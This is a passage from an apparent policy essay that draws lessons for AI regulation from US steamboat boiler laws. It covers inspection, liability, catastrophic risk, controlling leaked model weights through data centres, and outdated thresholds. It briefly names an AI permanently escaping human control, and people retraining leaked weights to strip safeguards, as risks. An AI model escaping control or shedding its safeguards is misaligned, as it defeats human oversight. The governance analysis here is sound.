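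The note credits an 1871 law with making enforcement consistent by setting up a national Steamboat Inspection Service. Its main evidence is the *Sultana*, which exploded near Memphis in April 1865 with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard. Over 1,700 of them died, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prisons. Inspection failed, but the army had also helped to crowd the boat, and a stronger office in Washington might not have prevented the disaster. Explosions had already fallen sharply 18 years before the 1871 Act. Inspection also failed under the national service. In 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* burned in New York with rotten life preservers and useless fire hoses, weeks after a federal inspector had passed her, and about 1,000 people died.

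A national AI agency could hire the few available experts once, instead of each state having to find its own. That is a better reason to create one than the failure of the early state steamboat laws, which stopped at the state line. California can do more about AI than those states could about steamboats, because a developer that tests a model or publishes a safety framework to satisfy California has done so for users everywhere.

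### Finding allies inside the industry

Steamboat owners disagreed about the 1852 bill, and skilled engineers lobbied for it. AI companies and their staff have also split over particular bills. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, which several of those companies opposed. Lawmakers should therefore be wary of anyone who claims to speak for the whole industry.

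Advocates of AI safety rules should also check what their allies stand to gain. The engineers' 1844 bill would have let established engineers examine their own competitors and keep the fees. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes a similar bargain in 1906, when the largest meatpackers came to support federal inspection after Congress agreed that taxpayers would pay for it. Smaller firms found the other costs harder to bear. A large AI company might likewise welcome an expensive audit that a new competitor could not afford. Congress set a good example for dealing with self-interested allies when it accepted the steamboat engineers' help but gave the examinations to federal inspectors.

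Congress also gave river engineers a power that AI employees lack. A captain who overruled his engineer's warning about damaged machinery was liable, along with the owners, for any resulting injury to passengers. An AI law could impose the same liability when a company releases a model over the written objection of its head of safety testing. Under such a rule, ignoring Condron's doubts about the Tacoma bridge would have cost its builders much more. Companies might respond by promoting people who never object, so an outside body would need some say in who heads safety testing.

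### Waiting for accidents to teach

Steamboats on the western rivers had nearly 250 boiler explosions between 1825 and 1852. Each was terrible for the people nearby, but the country survived them all and could learn by comparing one year with the next. People can learn from some AI accidents in the same way. But if a model helped someone start a pandemic, or permanently escaped human control, there might be no chance to apply the lessons.

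Leveson argued in 2004 that as accidents became more destructive, engineers would have to put more effort into preventing the first one. Kierans and colleagues want governments to settle who is liable for AI disasters while the risks are visible but before harm occurs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a stronger proposal called "affirmative safety", which comes from nuclear regulation. A developer would have to show in advance that certain risks were below a set level. Steamboat owners had to prove they had been careful only after someone sued them over an explosion.

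People disagree about how likely an irreversible AI disaster is. Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe can seem less clear for AI than for nuclear power. A sceptic could add that small accidents give plenty of warning. Steamboat inspectors did learn from defective boilers that they found before they exploded.

However, engineers learned from near misses more reliably than politicians acted on them. The House let a good bill die in 1832, a very safe year, and passed a worse one after the *Moselle* exploded. Lawmakers have done better on AI so far, since California, New York and Illinois all acted without a disaster on that scale. But their laws mostly require disclosure, and we do not yet know whether legislators will accept costlier rules before many people die.

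### Withholding papers from something people can copy

A customs collector could keep an uninspected steamboat from trading legally because the boat was a single large object that had to call at ports. An AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and a trillion of them fit on a one-terabyte portable drive if each takes up one byte. A developer cannot recall the weights once it has published them. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. People who have a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards, usually for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

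The best reply is that owning the file is not enough. To run that trillion-number model at a useful speed, someone would need to hold all of it in fast memory, which takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 12.5.

Training such a model takes thousands of chips. A government can find large data centres much more easily than files, so it could control data centres as it once controlled ports. But this would work less well each year as training gets cheaper. The law-review note cites a projection that a training run that cost $155 million in 2024 will cost only about $31 million by 2029.

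Refusing papers still makes sense for models that run only on the developer's computers, because the company can switch one off within minutes. A collector would have needed much longer to catch a boat that had already left for New Orleans. Downloadable models must be inspected before release, because the developer can't recall the copies. Congress also required a boiler test before first use, but an inspector who missed a defect then could still order repairs later.

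### Fast-changing designs and slow laws

Western boilers changed slowly enough for Congress to base a rule on a 42-inch drum of quarter-inch iron and expect it to stay useful for years. AI models change within months, so an auditor who visits once a year might spend most of the visit on a model the company has already replaced.

Numbers in an AI law can go out of date just as quickly. SB 1047 would have covered models only if they used more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million to train. As computing got cheaper, equally powerful models would have dropped out of the law. Britain made the opposite mistake with an 1865 law that limited steam vehicles on roads to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had heavy traction engines in mind, but the speed limits also applied to the light motor cars that came later, and Parliament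 did not raise them until 1896.

Parts of the 1852 Act aged better. Inspectors rated every boiler against a standard one, so the rule could cover sizes that Congress had not listed. Congress left other rules to the supervising inspectors and ordered them to collect evidence from experienced people about the causes of explosions. The Treasury had to pass this evidence to Congress with recommendations for further laws. An AI law could similarly set the duties and let a board revise the tests several times a year. It could also regulate each company's process for testing and releasing models, which changes less often than the models.

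The 14-year delay between the two federal laws is harder to defend. Multiplying the economists' death rates by their traffic figures gives about 1,550 deaths from explosions on the western rivers between 1839 and 1852. If the later law had applied throughout and prevented two-thirds of them, it would have saved about 1,000 lives. That estimate is probably too high, because good pumps and glass water gauges were not widely available until about 1850. But the Senate Committee on Commerce had proposed pressure tests and a better way of paying inspectors by March 1840, so most of the delay was not spent working out what was wrong.

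AI would change far more than steamboats did during a similar delay. Fourteen years before 2026, the field's most celebrated new result was a program that sorted photographs into categories. Supporters of a slower approach can point to the red flags, or to the safety-valve rule of 1838, as examples of lawmakers acting before they understood a machine. Those examples are good reasons to review a law often, but they do not justify leaving a weak one alone after its faults are known, as Congress did after 1840.

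### What one case can prove

The 1852 Act introduced pressure tests, licences, salaried inspectors and better pumps within a few months of each other, so the fall in explosions is evidence for the whole package. Crediting any single part requires an argument about how it worked or evidence from another case. The Gujarat experiment provides such evidence for the lesson about paying inspectors, making it much stronger. The lesson about protecting reports relies more on evidence from aviation than from steamboats.

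Writers can also choose the case that suits their view, such as steamboats to argue for more AI regulation or the red flags to argue for less. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that researchers who take lessons from nuclear power and other high-risk industries are quite optimistic about domestic regulation of AI safety. Their optimism may come partly from studying industries where regulation eventually worked. Using several cases helps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, cites material on consumer-product recalls, NASA, aviation and Chernobyl. Kierans and colleagues recommend matching each kind of AI harm to the industry that has best dealt with a similar one, which seems sensible if the match is based on how the harm happens.

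Britain used the same boiler technology as the United States but recorded far fewer deaths. *Topics in Software Safety*, a set of course slides that covers much of Leveson's history, reports that steam explosions killed 14 people in the United Kingdom in 1905 and 383 in the United States. The slides attribute the difference to tough British standards. But *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a witness who complained to a parliamentary committee in 1870 that factory boilers were "left without any inspection whatever". In the following decades, insurers and private associations inspected the boilers of many British factory owners, and from 1882 the government investigated explosions. The death figures are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country. Even so, Britain's experience suggests that private inspection can work if the inspector has to pay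 when a boiler bursts. AI insurers could play a similar role for ordinary losses, but probably not for a catastrophe too large to insure.

A single case is most useful as evidence against a claim that something can never happen. The 1852 steamboat safety rules worked while scientists were still arguing about what caused explosions, and by 1860 people travelled about a third more miles a year on western steamboats than in 1852. Some opponents of regulation had said that nobody could write a useful safety rule until scientists settled the cause, and that regulation would hold back the West.
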